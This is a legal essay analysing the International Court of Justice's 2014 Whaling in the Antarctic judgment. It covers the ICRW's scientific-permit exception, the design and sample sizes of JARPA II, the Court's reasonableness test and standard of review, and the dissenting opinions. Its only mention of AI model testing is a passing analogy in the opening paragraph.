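# Judicial review of research design: Whaling in the Antarctic and the testing of AI capabilities

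## The dispute over Japan's Antarctic whaling programme

Australia sued Japan at the International Court of Justice, which settles legal disputes between states, over JARPA II, a programme under which Japanese ships killed an average of about 450 minke whales a year in the Southern Ocean. Japan defended the killing as science. In *Whaling in the Antarctic*, its judgment of 31 March 2014, the Court held that the programme was not "for purposes of scientific research", as a 1946 treaty required for it to be lawful. To decide this, the judges, who were not scientists, had to examine the study's design, including its sample size. A court deciding whether an AI company had tested its model properly would be in much the same position.

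### The whaling treaty and its exception for science

The treaty is the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling (ICRW). Fifteen governments signed it on 2 December 1946, according to the official U.S. government print, *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1948). Japan joined in 1951. The preamble states two aims: to conserve whale stocks and thereby to "make possible the orderly development of the whaling industry". These aims later came into conflict, and in court Australia stressed the first and Japan the second. The judges accepted both aims and therefore refused to read the treaty's exception for research either narrowly or broadly.

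The ICRW's catch limits are in an annex, the Schedule, rather than in its main text. The International Whaling Commission, on which every member government has one seat, can amend the Schedule by three quarters of the votes cast. An amendment does not bind a government that objected in time and has not withdrawn its objection. The Commission can also pass resolutions, but these are only recommendations.

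In 1982 the Commission amended the Convention's Schedule to impose a moratorium on commercial whaling. Paragraph 10(e) of the International Whaling Commission's *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, 1946, Schedule* (2018) sets the catch limit for killing "for commercial purposes" at zero, beginning with the 1985/86 season on the open sea. The Commission planned to revisit the moratorium and promised a comprehensive assessment of its effects by 1990 at the latest. Japan objected, then withdrew its objection in 1986, under American threats of trade sanctions according to Australia. The withdrawal took effect for open-sea whaling on 1 May 1987.

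Paragraph 10(d) of the Schedule also forbids factory ships, which process whales at sea, from taking or treating most kinds of whale, but not minke whales. Paragraph 7(b) bans commercial whaling in the Southern Ocean Sanctuary, which surrounds Antarctica. Japan objected to the sanctuary as it applies to Antarctic minke whales, so it has never been bound by the ban for that species.

Whaling for research is exempt from all of these rules. Article VIII(1) of the ICRW begins "Notwithstanding anything contained in this Convention" and allows any member government to give its nationals a special permit to "kill, take and treat whales for purposes of scientific research". The government may limit the number of whales and set such other conditions as it "thinks fit", and whaling that accords with the Article "shall be exempt from the operation of this Convention". The government does not need the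 agreement of any other state or the Commission. Article VIII(2) requires the permit holder to process the carcasses as far as practicable and lets the government direct what happens to the proceeds, so selling the whale meat is not in itself a breach.

Much of the legal argument concerned the scope of the words "thinks fit". On a plain reading, they let the state decide the number of whales and the other conditions. The parties disagreed about whether they also let the state decide if the whaling is for research at all. Japan argued that the state issuing the permit was best placed to judge this and enjoyed a "margin of appreciation", meaning that a court should respect the state's own view within certain limits. Australia answered that the purpose of a hunt is an objective matter. The judges agreed with Australia on this point. They held that a government may refuse a permit or set its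 terms, but that whether the whaling is for science "cannot depend simply on that State's perception".

### JARPA and JARPA II

Japan began its first Antarctic research programme, JARPA, in 1987-88, the season after the moratorium took effect, and ran it for eighteen years. The main purpose was to estimate biological quantities for the Antarctic minke whale, above all the natural death rate, that would help in managing the stock. The yearly sample was 300 minke whales at first and 400 later, give or take 10 per cent, and the total was more than 6,700. By comparison, the International Whaling Commission's *Resolution on JARPA II* (2005) states that Japan killed 840 whales for research worldwide in the 31 years before the moratorium.

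Australia saw JARPA as commercial whaling in disguise. It noted that a study group had advised the Japanese government in 1984 to take up scientific whaling "in order to continue whaling in the Southern Ocean". Japan replied that the case for the moratorium had been a lack of data, so collecting data was the natural response. These accounts are closer than they sound, because a programme can be real research and also prepare for the return of whaling. Japan wrote openly in the Government of Japan's *Plan for the Second Phase of the Japanese Whale Research Program* (2005), the Research Plan for JARPA II, that it had started JARPA to resolve the scientific uncertainties and to prepare for the return of sustainable whaling. The legality of JARPA was not before the Court, which was judging only its successor, JARPA II.

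Japan submitted the Research Plan in March 2005 and sent out the first ships that November. The permits went to the Institute of Cetacean Research, a foundation that the government subsidises and supervises. The plan has four objectives:

1. Monitoring the Antarctic ecosystem: whale numbers, pregnancy rates and age at maturity, the supply of krill (the small crustaceans that these whales eat), pollutants, and conditions in the sea.
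2. Modelling competition among whale species, and working out from the model what future management should aim for.
3. Tracing how the boundaries between whale stocks shift over time and space.
4. Improving the procedure for managing Antarctic minke whales.

The second objective is based on the krill surplus hypothesis. Twentieth-century whalers removed most of the large whales from the Southern Ocean, including fin and humpback whales. According to the hypothesis, this left a surplus of krill, which allowed the smaller minke whale to multiply. The large species have been recovering since bans on catching humpback whales in 1963 and fin whales in 1976, so the three species now compete for the same food and the minke whale may decline.

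This matters for catch limits, and therefore for the fourth objective. The Commission has adopted the Revised Management Procedure, a formula for setting quotas in any future commercial hunt, but has not fully implemented it. The Government of Japan argued that if minke numbers fell because humpbacks were eating the krill, the formula would cut the quota unnecessarily, perhaps to zero, as if over-hunting had caused the fall. A model covering several species could correct this.

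It is less clear how firmly the programme was tied to the krill surplus hypothesis. In the Research Plan, Japan promised to test several hypotheses, including the krill surplus. But it told the Court that JARPA II "does not purport to verify the validity" of that hypothesis and was building a model that might explain changes in whale numbers. One of Australia's experts called the krill surplus the only clearly identifiable hypothesis in the programme.

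The Research Plan set a target for each full season of 850 Antarctic minke whales, plus or minus 10 per cent (up to 935), 50 fin whales and 50 humpback whales. During a two-year feasibility study, the minke target already applied in full, but the fleet was to take at most ten fin whales a season and no humpbacks. A minke whale weighs 8 to 10 tons and a fin whale 60 to 80. This difference mattered later because the fleet's main ship could not haul the larger animals on board.

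Japan also planned sighting surveys, skin biopsies and satellite tags, but argued that some data could come only from dead whales: age from the ear plugs, reproductive history from the ovaries, and diet from the stomach. The programme had no end date and was to run in six-year phases, with a review after each. The case came to centre on how Japan had calculated its three targets.

### Scientific review without a veto

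The Commission has had a Scientific Committee since 1950. Most of its members are scientists whom the member governments nominate; outside scientists may attend but not vote. Paragraph 30 of the Schedule, which dates from 1979, obliges a government to send in a proposed permit early enough for the Committee to review it and comment. The proposal should specify four things:

- the objectives of the research;
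- the number, sex, size and stock of the animals;
- the openings for foreign scientists to take part;
- the possible effect on the conservation of the stock.

The Committee can criticise a proposal and reports its views to the Commission, but it cannot stop the permit. When its members disagree, it usually does not adopt the majority's view.

In 2005 the reviewers' guidelines were Annex Y, which accepted research that was essential for managing a stock, would help to assess the moratorium, or met "other critically important research needs". A stricter set, Annex P, followed in 2008. Under the revised version, the International Whaling Commission's *Process for the Review of Special Permit Proposals and Research Results* (2012), proposers should quantify their objectives where they can, estimate the statistical power of their methods (the chance of detecting a real effect), set intermediate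 targets, and explain why non-lethal methods or existing data would not be enough. A small panel of invited experts then considers, among other things, whether the methods are likely to achieve the objectives in the time proposed. The proposers present their case and answer questions, but the panel deliberates without them. The full Committee may discuss the panel's report but not amend it, and the papers then go to the Commission. This process is more demanding than the earlier one, but it still has no step at which anyone approves or refuses the permit.

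JARPA II showed that the review could do little. When the Research Plan came before the Committee in 2005, 63 participants declined to take part because the Committee had not yet completed its final review of JARPA. They submitted separate comments criticising the new plan's objectives and methods. The Commission then passed its *Resolution on JARPA II*, which "strongly urges" Japan to withdraw the proposal or obtain the information without killing whales, but Japan went ahead with the programme.

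Nick Gales, a government scientist who became one of Australia's experts in the case, said in the Australian Antarctic Division's *The laws of whaling* that people on the Committee often dismissed criticism as political or as opinion, and that many scientists became reluctant to take sides. Gales is not neutral, but the 2005 walkout fits his description of a committee that could not settle the dispute by scientific argument.

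### Before the Court

Australia filed its case on 31 May 2010. Japan argued that the Court had no jurisdiction because Australia had excluded disputes about the exploitation of contested sea areas when it accepted the Court's authority. The judges unanimously rejected this argument because the exclusion applied only between states with overlapping maritime claims, and Japan claimed no waters there.

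New Zealand intervened in 2012, which allowed it to argue how the treaty should be read without becoming a party to the case. The hearings ran from 26 June to 16 July 2013. Australia called two experts: Marc Mangel, a mathematical biologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Gales, then Chief Scientist of the Australian Antarctic Program. Japan called Lars Walløe, an emeritus professor at the University of Oslo who advised the Norwegian government on marine mammals.

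All three experts submitted written statements in advance, and each side could answer the other's in writing. The experts then testified in person. Counsel for the side that had called them examined them, opposing counsel cross-examined them, and several judges asked questions. The Court could have appointed its own expert but did not. Payne (2014), in *Australia v. Japan*, a commentary for the American Society of International Law, contrasts this with an earlier dispute over pulp mills on the River Uruguay, after which some of the Court's own judges sharply criticised its handling of scientific evidence. Payne considers the new procedure a real advance. Questioning did at least produce admissions that the Court could use, including some from Japan's own expert.

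The Court found by twelve votes to four that the JARPA II permits fell outside Article VIII. Judges Owada, Abraham, Bennouna and Yusuf dissented. Without that Article's exemption, Japan had broken the moratorium in every year in which it issued permits, and had broken the rules on factory ships and the sanctuary in the seasons when its fleet took fin whales. By the same majority, the Court ordered Japan to revoke any JARPA II permit and to grant no more under that programme. It declined to add a general order against whaling that is not for research, since the treaty already binds every member on that point. The order therefore did not rule out a new, better-designed programme.

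Although the Court ruled against Japan on the substance of its plan, it found by thirteen votes to three that Japan had met its procedural duty under paragraph 30. Australia had complained that Japan did not submit each year's permits for review beforehand and that the permits contained too little detail. The Court reasoned that Japan had submitted the Research Plan before granting the first permit, that the plan contained the information paragraph 30 requires, and that under the Committee's practice an unchanged programme of several years did not need a new review each season. Judges Sebutinde and Bhandari dissented on this point, as did Hilary Charlesworth, whom Australia had chosen to sit because the bench had no Australian member. They thought the duty to co-operate with the Commission required more.

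The parties also disagreed about how closely the Court should examine that substance. Lawyers call this the standard of review, and it applies when a court examines a decision that someone else had the power to make. Suppose a teacher gives an essay 52 marks out of 100 and the pupil appeals to the head of department. The head might ignore the teacher's mark and grade the essay afresh, which lawyers call de novo review. She might ask only whether the teacher had marked in good faith, in which case almost any mark would survive. Or she might ask the teacher to justify the 52 against the published marking scheme and let it stand if the reasons are sound, even though she would have given 58 herself. The Court's approach to JARPA II was closest to the third. It considered whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to Japan's stated objectives.

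## What the Court asked: is the design reasonable for the programme's own objectives?

The test comes from the phrase "for purposes of scientific research" in Article VIII(1) of the ICRW. The International Court of Justice held that the phrase sets two requirements. The programme must involve scientific research, and the killing must be "for purposes of" that research. Australia had proposed this reading and Japan did not contest it. On this reading, a government can run a real research programme and still have no right to kill the whales, because the killing may not serve the research.

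The judges required very little of the programme under the term "scientific research". To decide whether it was "for purposes of" such research, they looked at the use of lethal methods and asked whether "the programme's design and implementation are reasonable in relation to achieving its stated objectives". The design is what the plan sets out, and the implementation is what the fleet and the scientists then do. The Court called this test an objective standard. A government that grants a permit has already decided that the killing is for research, so the judges expected Japan to explain the basis for that decision.

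### What counts as scientific research

The ICRW does not define "scientific research". *Whales, science, and scientific whaling in the International Court of Justice* (Mangel, 2016) reports that about forty international environmental agreements use the term without defining it. Australia had asked Mangel to draw up criteria for the case, and presented four of them to the judges as the essential characteristics of research. Japan offered no definition of its own and argued that a scientist's opinion cannot settle what a treaty means.

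Australia's list began with defined and achievable objectives, stated as questions or hypotheses and aimed at knowledge important for conserving and managing whales. The experts on both sides agreed that research should start from particular questions, but disagreed about how specific a hypothesis has to be. The Court noted this disagreement without resolving it. It had already held that a research programme should "foster scientific knowledge" but need not aim at conservation or sustainable whaling. The Scientific Committee's guidelines, Annex P, also allow hypotheses with no direct connection to managing marine life.

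Australia also argued that research must use appropriate methods, which included killing whales only where no other method could meet the objective. Article VIII expressly allows killing and sets no such condition, so Australia drew the condition from the Commission's resolutions and guidelines. The judges answered that many of the resolutions had passed without Japan's support, and that those adopted by consensus contained only a request that governments take non-lethal methods into account. That left Japan with a weaker duty to give non-lethal methods proper consideration.

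The judges accepted that peer review is common scientific practice, but did not think work had to be peer reviewed to count as research. The ICRW also has its own arrangement, under which the Scientific Committee reviews permits. All three governments agreed with the last criterion, avoiding harm to whale stocks. But Australia did not claim that JARPA II would harm the stocks, even if the fleet met its targets in full, so this criterion could not affect the result.

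The Court also had a general reason for refusing the list. It thought the criteria described what one expert regarded as well-conceived research, which is narrower than what "scientific research" means in the treaty. This seems right as far as it goes, since a badly planned experiment is still an experiment. But the Court declined to offer another definition, and found that JARPA II's activities could "broadly be characterized" as scientific research.

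Mangel's own account of his four criteria differs from the version in the judgment. The Court recorded one of them as "appropriate methods", but Mangel lists a process for setting the number of whales killed, based on sound statistics and the accuracy that the objectives require. He also presents the four as criteria for the whole phrase "a program for purposes of scientific research", and had used them to conclude that JARPA II collected data but was not such a programme. So the judges rejected his list as a definition of research, then examined several of the same matters, above all sample sizes, when they considered purpose.

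### Seven features, and three things the Court would not judge

To decide whether a design is reasonable, a court has to know where to look. The Court drew seven features from the arguments of the parties:

1. the decisions about using lethal methods;
2. the scale on which the programme uses them;
3. the method for choosing sample sizes;
4. how the target sample sizes compare with the actual take;
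5. the time frame;
6. the scientific output;
7. how far the programme co-ordinates its work with related research.

The Court said the relevant elements "may include" these, so the list is open. The judges gave the features no weights, set no threshold for any of them, and considered JARPA II "as a whole". Sebutinde (2014), a member of the majority, criticised this approach in *Separate opinion of Judge Sebutinde*. She agreed in principle that JARPA II was unlawful but thought the Court should have specified the criteria that guided its finding.

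The Court was more definite about what it would not decide. It would not judge the merit or importance of the objectives, ask whether the design was the best possible way to achieve them, or settle any question of scientific or whaling policy. It was therefore not for the judges to say whether competition for krill deserves a research programme, or whether people ought to hunt whales at all. They asked whether a government with these objectives could reasonably have adopted this plan. A mediocre design could pass that test, so the possibility of a better one did not count against Japan.

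The Court did not say where it had found this test, though scholars trace it to disputes in the World Trade Organization.

### Motives and meat

Australia wanted the judges to consider Japan's actual motives. It argued that if a government pursued goals beyond science, such as providing jobs or maintaining a whaling fleet, this would show that the killing was not for research. Japan accepted that it could not issue special permits for commercial purposes, but it claimed the right to do research that might help it resume commercial whaling. It pointed out that the moratorium itself calls for review based on the best scientific advice.

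The Court did not adopt Australia's view. A state often has more than one goal when it adopts a policy, and the intentions of individual officials do not decide whether a programme is for research. An official may therefore hope for jobs or whale meat without making the programme unlawful. But the research objectives alone "must be sufficient to justify the programme", so those hopes cannot make up for a gap in the scientific case. A judge applying this rule sets the other motives aside and asks whether the research objectives explain the number of whales killed.

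The Court gave little weight to motive, as its handling of a statement from October 2012 shows. The head of Japan's Fisheries Agency had told a parliamentary subcommittee that people prized minke meat for its flavour and aroma as sashimi, and that the Southern Ocean programme "was necessary to achieve a stable supply of minke whale meat". The Court did not treat this as proof of the programme's purpose. It used the remark to assess Japan's argument that commercial whalers take only valuable species, while researchers also take species with little or no market value. JARPA II took almost nothing but minke whales, and the official's remark showed that minke were valuable, so the judges concluded that the choice of species gave Japan's case no support.

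The Court applied the same reasoning to the sale of whale meat. Selling meat to fund research does not by itself put a permit outside Article VIII, but a government may not raise money for the research by killing more whales than the research objectives reasonably require.

Xue (2014), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Xue*, gave funding more weight than the majority did. She voted with the majority but for partly different reasons, and she considered funding central because it bore directly on how many whales Japan killed. Japan's expert, Walløe, had the impression that funding had influenced the sample sizes, and he saw nothing wrong with that. In her view, Japan had failed to show that fundraising was merely incidental, and could at least have told the Court how it paid for JARPA II and whether it had other sources of money. She wrote that a sample size dictated by fundraising is not "objectively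 reasonable". The majority's rule is easier to apply because any excess without a scientific explanation counts against the permit, whatever the reason for it.

### Three invented programmes

Some simple cases show how the test works. Suppose first that a government wants to know, every year and to within five percentage points, what share of adult female minke whales are pregnant. Its scientists have no other aim, and they give the meat away. They examine 20 adult females a year. The usual 95 per cent margin of error for a share *p* in a random sample of *n* animals is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If the true share is 80 per cent, the margin for 20 animals is about 18 points either way. To reduce it to five points, the scientists would need to examine about 250 a year.

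This is plainly research, and nobody doubts the scientists' sincerity. Yet the plan cannot achieve its stated objective because it kills too few whales, as a quick calculation with the formula would have shown. Unless the scientists have some further explanation, they should expect to fail the test. If their objective had been to estimate the average share over twelve years, the same 20 animals a year would have given them 240, which is nearly enough. For the original objective, if they had planned for 280 animals a year to allow for spoiled samples, a critic might have preferred a smaller number, but the design would be reasonable.

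A fleet owner who wants to sell whale meat, and says so in interviews, could run the same study properly. His programme would pass if his ships took the 250 animals at random, the scientists published the results, and the meat paid for the fuel. If he took 400 because 250 did not cover his costs, the programme would be in serious trouble, because the research would not account for the other 150. The whole permit would probably be invalid, and he would lose the exemption for all 400. In JARPA II the Court ruled against the permits as a whole and did not try to work out how many whales Japan could lawfully have killed.

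The third programme has a trivial objective and a sound design. A government wants to know the average length of a minke whale's left flipper to within two centimetres. If the lengths typically vary by about ten centimetres around the average (the standard deviation), about 96 whales are enough. The scientists take exactly that number, finish in one season and share their data with everyone who asks. A court applying the test could ask why the whales had to die, since photographs or old carcasses might serve as well. If the scientists had a good answer, the programme would pass, because the court would not ask whether anyone needs to know the flipper length.

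Most people will accept the result for the fleet owner. The other two results are harder to accept, and each matches an objection critics have made to the judgment.

### Research that is not for purposes of research

A badly designed study fails the Court's test even when its only purpose is research. This sounds contradictory, and Yusuf (2014), in *Dissenting opinion of Judge Yusuf*, accused the majority of contradicting itself. He found it paradoxical to accept that JARPA II was broadly scientific research but deny that it was for purposes of scientific research. That would mean, he argued, that Japan had ended up doing research by accident. He also objected that the Court never defined "scientific research", so it was claiming to recognise what people do for the purpose of "term X" without being able to say what X is.

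Yusuf thought the distinction could make sense only where a commercial hunt collects some biological data on the side. The question would then be which purpose predominated, and nobody had proved that Japan's hunt was commercial. He pointed out that scientists sailed with the fleet and that the Scientific Committee had recommended using JARPA II data. Between 1988 and 2013, JARPA and JARPA II had also led to 100 scientific outputs that used only non-lethal data. He argued that ruling against Japan despite this evidence amounted to finding bad faith without saying so, although international law does not presume bad faith.

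Part of this evidence does not address the point in dispute, which is why the programmes had to kill whales. A hundred outputs from non-lethal work are good evidence that the programmes involved research, but the majority had already accepted that for JARPA II.

The best reply to the paradox starts from the grammar of Article VIII, where "for purposes of scientific research" modifies the verbs "kill, take and treat". The killing itself must be for purposes of research, as the Court said when it explained why the two requirements are cumulative. Suppose a clinic draws half a litre of blood from each patient for a test that needs a teaspoonful. The test is real medicine, but it does not explain why the clinic took the rest of the blood. Similarly, even without any accident, a programme can contain real research that accounts for only some of the killing, or for none of it.

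This resolves the paradox where a programme kills too many whales, but it works less well where the programme kills too few, as in the pregnancy study. There the scientists kill every whale for research, in the ordinary sense of the words, but do the research badly. The Court has to answer that "for purposes of" is about justification, meaning whether the stated objective is a good enough reason to kill these animals in this way. That is a possible reading of the treaty, and it has the advantage that nobody has to determine what a government actually intended. But it stretches the usual meaning of "purpose", and to that extent I think Yusuf has a point.

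His charge of concealed bad faith is easier to answer. Greenwood (2014), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Greenwood*, called the opening sentence of Article VIII(1) "a shield, not a sword". It gives governments a power and imposes no duty that Japan could break. A government that exceeds the power, even by honest mistake, loses the exemption, and its whaling must then comply with the moratorium. Governments must also use the power in good faith. Greenwood did not accept that Japan had acted in bad faith, but still voted against Japan.

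The moratorium sets a zero limit on killing whales "for commercial purposes", and Yusuf objected that the majority had applied it without showing that JARPA II was commercial. He also wrote that the majority had recognised that the programme was not commercial. In fact the Court left the question open because it saw no need to answer it. It read the Schedule as covering all whaling except research under Article VIII and aboriginal subsistence whaling, because otherwise some undefined kinds of whaling would escape regulation. Greenwood added that Japan's own counsel had spoken of only three categories, and that Japan never argued that whaling outside Article VIII might be something other than commercial. The majority therefore had good grounds in this case, though its reading has the odd result that the scientists who gave their meat away would breach a ban on commercial whaling.

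The result also does not depend on splitting the phrase in two. Xue objected to the split almost as strongly as Yusuf did. She thought that "for purposes of" could not be read apart from the words that follow it, and that whether an activity involves research is a question of fact, on which a court should presume in the government's favour until the other side proves otherwise. Yet she agreed that judges may have to examine a programme's design against its objectives to see whether the permits genuinely serve research. She did so and found that Japan had not justified the scale of the killing.

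### Objectives that a government chooses for itself

The flipper study raises a different worry, which is that if the judges take the objectives as given, a government can pass the test by choosing objectives that suit the hunt it already wants. Gogarty and Lawrence, legal scholars at the University of Tasmania, argue in *The ICJ Whaling Case* (2017) that the test is circular because it leaves "scientific research" undefined and measures the programme against aims that the government wrote itself. The state would in effect decide the scope of its own obligation. Their example is a study of how eating whale meat affects public health. Killing whales would necessarily be part of the method, so the design would fit the objective.

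Gogarty and Lawrence add that the Court did use a definition of research, without admitting it. They infer from remarks scattered through the judgment that JARPA II counted as research for four reasons: it had stated objectives, these matched the categories in the Commission's guidelines, it collected and analysed data systematically, and scientists carried it out. The judges never explained why these features mattered and others, such as novelty or rigour, did not. It would not be difficult to design a programme that met all four criteria.

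Mangel takes a more favourable view, even though the judges had declined to adopt his definition. He was a witness for Australia, which won the case and had engaged him as a consultant. He argues that even without a definition, "the process of science is interwoven in the standard of review". A court that asks how a programme set its sample sizes, whether it adjusted them when the catch fell short, and what it published is asking what a scientist would ask. He thinks the method of taking the stated objectives at face value and then checking the work against them is very general, and that courts could use it in other disputes about science.

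Stating an objective commits a government, because others can then judge the programme against it. Japan chose JARPA II's objectives freely, and lost because the Court found the programme's design unreasonable for achieving them. The public-health study would be harder to defend than its inventors suppose. Its scientists would have to say how much meat they needed, from how many whales, and why they could not use meat already in cold storage or study people who already eat it. It is hard to see how honest answers could justify killing hundreds of whales every year.

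Of the seven features, only the actual take and the scientific output have to wait for results. A reader can check the choice of lethal methods, the scale, the sample-size calculations and the time frame as soon as the plan appears, and can at least see what co-operation it proposes. Gogarty and Lawrence therefore go too far when they also object that nobody can apply the test until a programme has run for some years and produced data.

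Gogarty and Lawrence propose starting from the ordinary meaning of "scientific research", as Sebutinde did using a dictionary. They take this to mean the systematic pursuit of new knowledge with up-to-date methods. They would then require science to be the predominant aim. Independent experts would assess how much a programme contributes to knowledge, and the judges would weigh that against its commercial side. The flipper study would fail this test if the meat sold well. But the test would also require someone to rate the importance of a research question, which the Court had refused to do, and the fleet owner's sound study might fail because it made too much money.

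Their complaint does hold for the choice of precision. In the flipper study, a margin of two centimetres requires 96 whales and a margin of one centimetre requires 384, because halving the margin quadruples the sample. If the government writes "to within one centimetre" into its objective, a court that may not question objectives seems bound to accept the larger number. The judges did not face this difficulty with JARPA II, because Japan's objectives were broad and the precision appeared only in the sample-size calculations. The Court treated it there as a design choice that Japan had to explain. A government that had studied the judgment might move the figure into the objectives. A court could answer that precision is part of the design wherever the plan mentions it. That would fit the majority's reasoning, but the majority did not say so.

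## How much deference a court owes to scientific judgment

A court that asks whether a research plan is reasonable must also decide how closely to examine it. Lawyers use "reasonable" both for a test that only absurd decisions fail and for one that requires the decision-maker to give good reasons. The judges in the whaling case were divided over which test to apply. All four who dissented on the legality of JARPA II thought the majority had taken over work that belonged to scientists.

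### Four depths of review

The invented pregnancy study needed about 250 adult female whales a year to reach the precision it promised. Suppose that the government's permit allows 400. Whether the permit is valid depends on the standard of review:

| Standard of review | What the court asks | A permit for 400 whales |
|---|---|---|
| Good faith only | Did the government honestly grant the permit for research? | Valid, unless someone proves that officials wanted the extra whales for something else |
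| "Arbitrary or capricious" | Could any sensible government have decided this? | Probably valid, though a permit for 4,000 would fail |
| Objective justifiability | Do coherent reasons and respectable evidence support the decision? | Valid if the government can explain the extra 150, for example by a need to compare age groups |
| De novo review | How many whales does the research need? | Invalid if the court arrives at 250 |

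The names in the table are less precise than they look. "Arbitrary or capricious" comes from American administrative law. Since the Supreme Court's *State Farm* decision of 1983, that standard has required an agency to examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation for its choice, which is close to objective justifiability. Japan used the phrase in a weaker sense, to mean a decision that nobody could defend.

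A standard of review also leaves open which party has the burden of proof. If nobody can say why the permit allows 400 whales, a court will reject the number if the government has to explain it, but will let it stand if the challenger has to prove it excessive.

### How Japan changed its position

Australia argued that checking only for good faith, with a strong presumption in the government's favour, would make collective management of a shared resource ineffective. It wanted the judges to look at objective evidence, including the programme's design, implementation and results. New Zealand also wanted an objective determination and pointed to the programme's methodology, design and characteristics. Neither country openly asked for de novo review, but Australia's proposed definition of research would have brought the Court close to it, because the judges would have had to decide for themselves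 whether any non-lethal method could have met the objectives.

For most of the case, Japan argued for much narrower review. It accepted that the International Court of Justice could review a permit, but only to see whether the decision was arbitrary or capricious, manifestly unreasonable, or made in bad faith. The Court summarised Japan's position as being that the judges' role was to protect the integrity of the process by which a government decides, not to review the decision itself.

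Near the end of the hearings, Vaughan Lowe, counsel for Japan, said that Japan agreed with Australia and New Zealand that the test was whether the state's decision was "objectively reasonable", or "supported by coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence" and in that sense "objectively justifiable". Japan had given up the argument that only an absurd or dishonest decision could fail the test.

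Japan's concession was narrower than it sounds. *Dissenting opinion of Judge Owada* (Owada, 2014) quotes more of the speech, in which Lowe told the judges that they could no more draw a line between science and non-science than decide what is art. In Japan's view, they should ask whether a state could reasonably regard JARPA II as scientific research. JARPA II would have passed that test easily, since even the majority was willing to call the programme's activities research in a broad sense. But the majority's test also covered the programme's design, and Japan lost on that point.

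### The beef hormone case

Lowe had taken his formula word for word from *United States – Continued Suspension of Obligations in the EC – Hormones Dispute* (2008), a decision of the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which heard appeals in trade disputes between governments. The European Communities had banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, and the United States had retaliated with tariffs. WTO rules allow a government to ban food imports on health grounds if it bases the ban on a risk assessment. The Europeans argued that a new assessment justified their ban and that the tariffs should end. A panel, which hears WTO disputes before any appeal, consulted scientists and found against the Europeans.

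The Appellate Body set the panel's decision aside, partly because the panel had in effect surveyed the scientists and adopted whichever view had the most support or the best argument. A panel must review the government's risk assessment without deferring to it completely or redoing it. If the panel decides whether the assessment is correct, it substitutes its own scientific judgment for the government's, so it may ask only whether coherent reasoning and respectable evidence support the assessment. It may use experts only to identify the scientific basis of the measure and to verify that this comes from a qualified and respected source, even one that holds a minority view.

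Owada concluded that any court is inherently limited when it deals with a question on which scientists disagree. He accused the majority of taking the WTO's formula out of context and using it "for the opposite purpose", to assess the whaling programme de novo. But between the passages he quoted is one that weakens his argument. In it, the Appellate Body told panels to check that the science is rigorous enough to count as reputable, that the government's reasoning is objective and coherent, and that the results of the assessment sufficiently warrant the measure. To follow these instructions, a panel has to compare the evidence with the measure the government based on it. The majority did something similar when it compared JARPA II's design with its objectives.

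A more serious difficulty is that the two treaties impose different duties. WTO rules oblige a government to have a risk assessment, so a panel can fairly ask to see the reasoning in it. The ICRW contains no such duty. Paragraph 30 of its Schedule requires a government to state its objectives and the number of whales, but does not expressly require it to show how it derived the number from the objectives. The majority therefore had to find the duty to explain elsewhere.

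### Owada's case for restraint

Owada, a former Japanese diplomat and past President of the Court, began with the structure of the ICRW. He saw it as a self-contained system in which governments had kept much of their autonomy, including the right to object to amendments. Research permits have a function in this system because governments that issue them collect data the Commission needs to manage the stocks, so he thought it was wrong to treat Article VIII as a mere exception to the rules.

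He also found support in the drafting history. In 1946 a delegate proposed requiring governments to consult the Commission before issuing research permits, but the conference did not adopt the idea. Owada concluded that the treaty leaves the design of the research mainly to the government. The Commission and its Scientific Committee check the research by reviewing and criticising it.

The drafting history shows that a government needs nobody's permission in advance, but it does not rule out a court examining the permit afterwards. Even Owada thought the Court could check whether the government had followed the procedures and whether the activities met the generally accepted notion of scientific research.

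Keith (2014), in *Declaration of Judge Keith*, agreed that a wide power for the state means limited review by the court, but he thought this power had real limits. The drafters put "thinks fit" at the end of the sentence, next to the restrictions and conditions, and did not write that a government may permit whaling for "what it considers to be" scientific research. A research programme on whales is also fairly concrete. Keith contrasted it with *Djibouti v. France* (2008), a dispute about judicial assistance in which a state relied on its own view of its "essential interests". The Court claimed some power of review even in that case. All the member governments also have a common interest in how the ICRW operates.

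Owada's reading is stronger on the number of whales. The words "thinks fit" apply expressly to "restrictions as to number", and the majority found the number hardest to accept. Xue thought the Court should have dealt with this point first. On the plain words, she did not find Japan's claim to a broad discretion untenable, and she complained that the majority had not explained its statement that the purpose of the whaling cannot depend on the state's perception.

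She explained that the discretion comes from the treaty and has to fit its aims. A government must avoid harming the stocks, pay attention to the limits on commercial whaling, and use its power reasonably and in good faith. A simpler answer in the text is that a restriction on number can only reduce what a permit allows, so a government's freedom to impose restrictions does not settle how many whales it may allow its scientists to kill.

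### Good faith

Owada next relied on the presumption that states act in good faith. He thought Australia could overcome it only with "conclusive and indisputable evidence", and that officials' other motives would be relevant only if they had been decisive in setting up the programme.

This argument matters only if a ruling against Japan implies that Japan was dishonest. Yusuf thought it did, as did Abraham in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Abraham* (2014). Abraham could not see how the Court could rule against a programme with scientific objectives, scientific methods and published results without at least casting doubt on Japan's good faith. He thought the majority's statement that it did not need to rule on bad faith was a matter of presentation.

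Greenwood, who voted against Japan, reviewed the main statements Australia offered as proof of bad faith. In 1984 the head of Japan's Fisheries Agency had told parliament that Southern Ocean whaling could continue if Japan presented it as research. This was 20 years before JARPA II, when Japan still objected to the moratorium. A retired head of the agency had written in a memoir that scientific whaling was the only way to "carry on with" whaling traditions. Australia later accepted that the correct translation was "pass on", which less strongly suggests an attempt to evade the ban. In 2013 a minister had said that he did not think Japan would ever stop whaling. Greenwood concluded that science was not Japan's only consideration, but that this fell well short of proving bad faith.

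Australia would probably have lost if it had needed to prove dishonesty. But on Greenwood's reading of Article VIII, an honest mistake is enough to lose the exemption, much as a tax inspector can disallow a deduction without showing that the taxpayer lied. The presumption of good faith therefore protects Japan's reputation but does not make its permits valid. The majority's position is stronger on this point.

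### What the parties had agreed

Owada was most critical of how the majority used Japan's late concession that a decision should be objectively reasonable. Australia had argued that judges should examine design and implementation. The majority combined the two positions and, according to Owada, wrote as if both governments had accepted the result. He called this "a gross misrepresentation" of what they had been prepared to accept.

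Yusuf agreed that Japan's formula concerned the state's decision to issue permits. He added that even Australia's counsel had called design and implementation only "instructive" in assessing a government's actual purpose, whereas the majority made them the whole object of the review. Xue also thought that the agreed test should apply mainly to the permits rather than to the programme in general.

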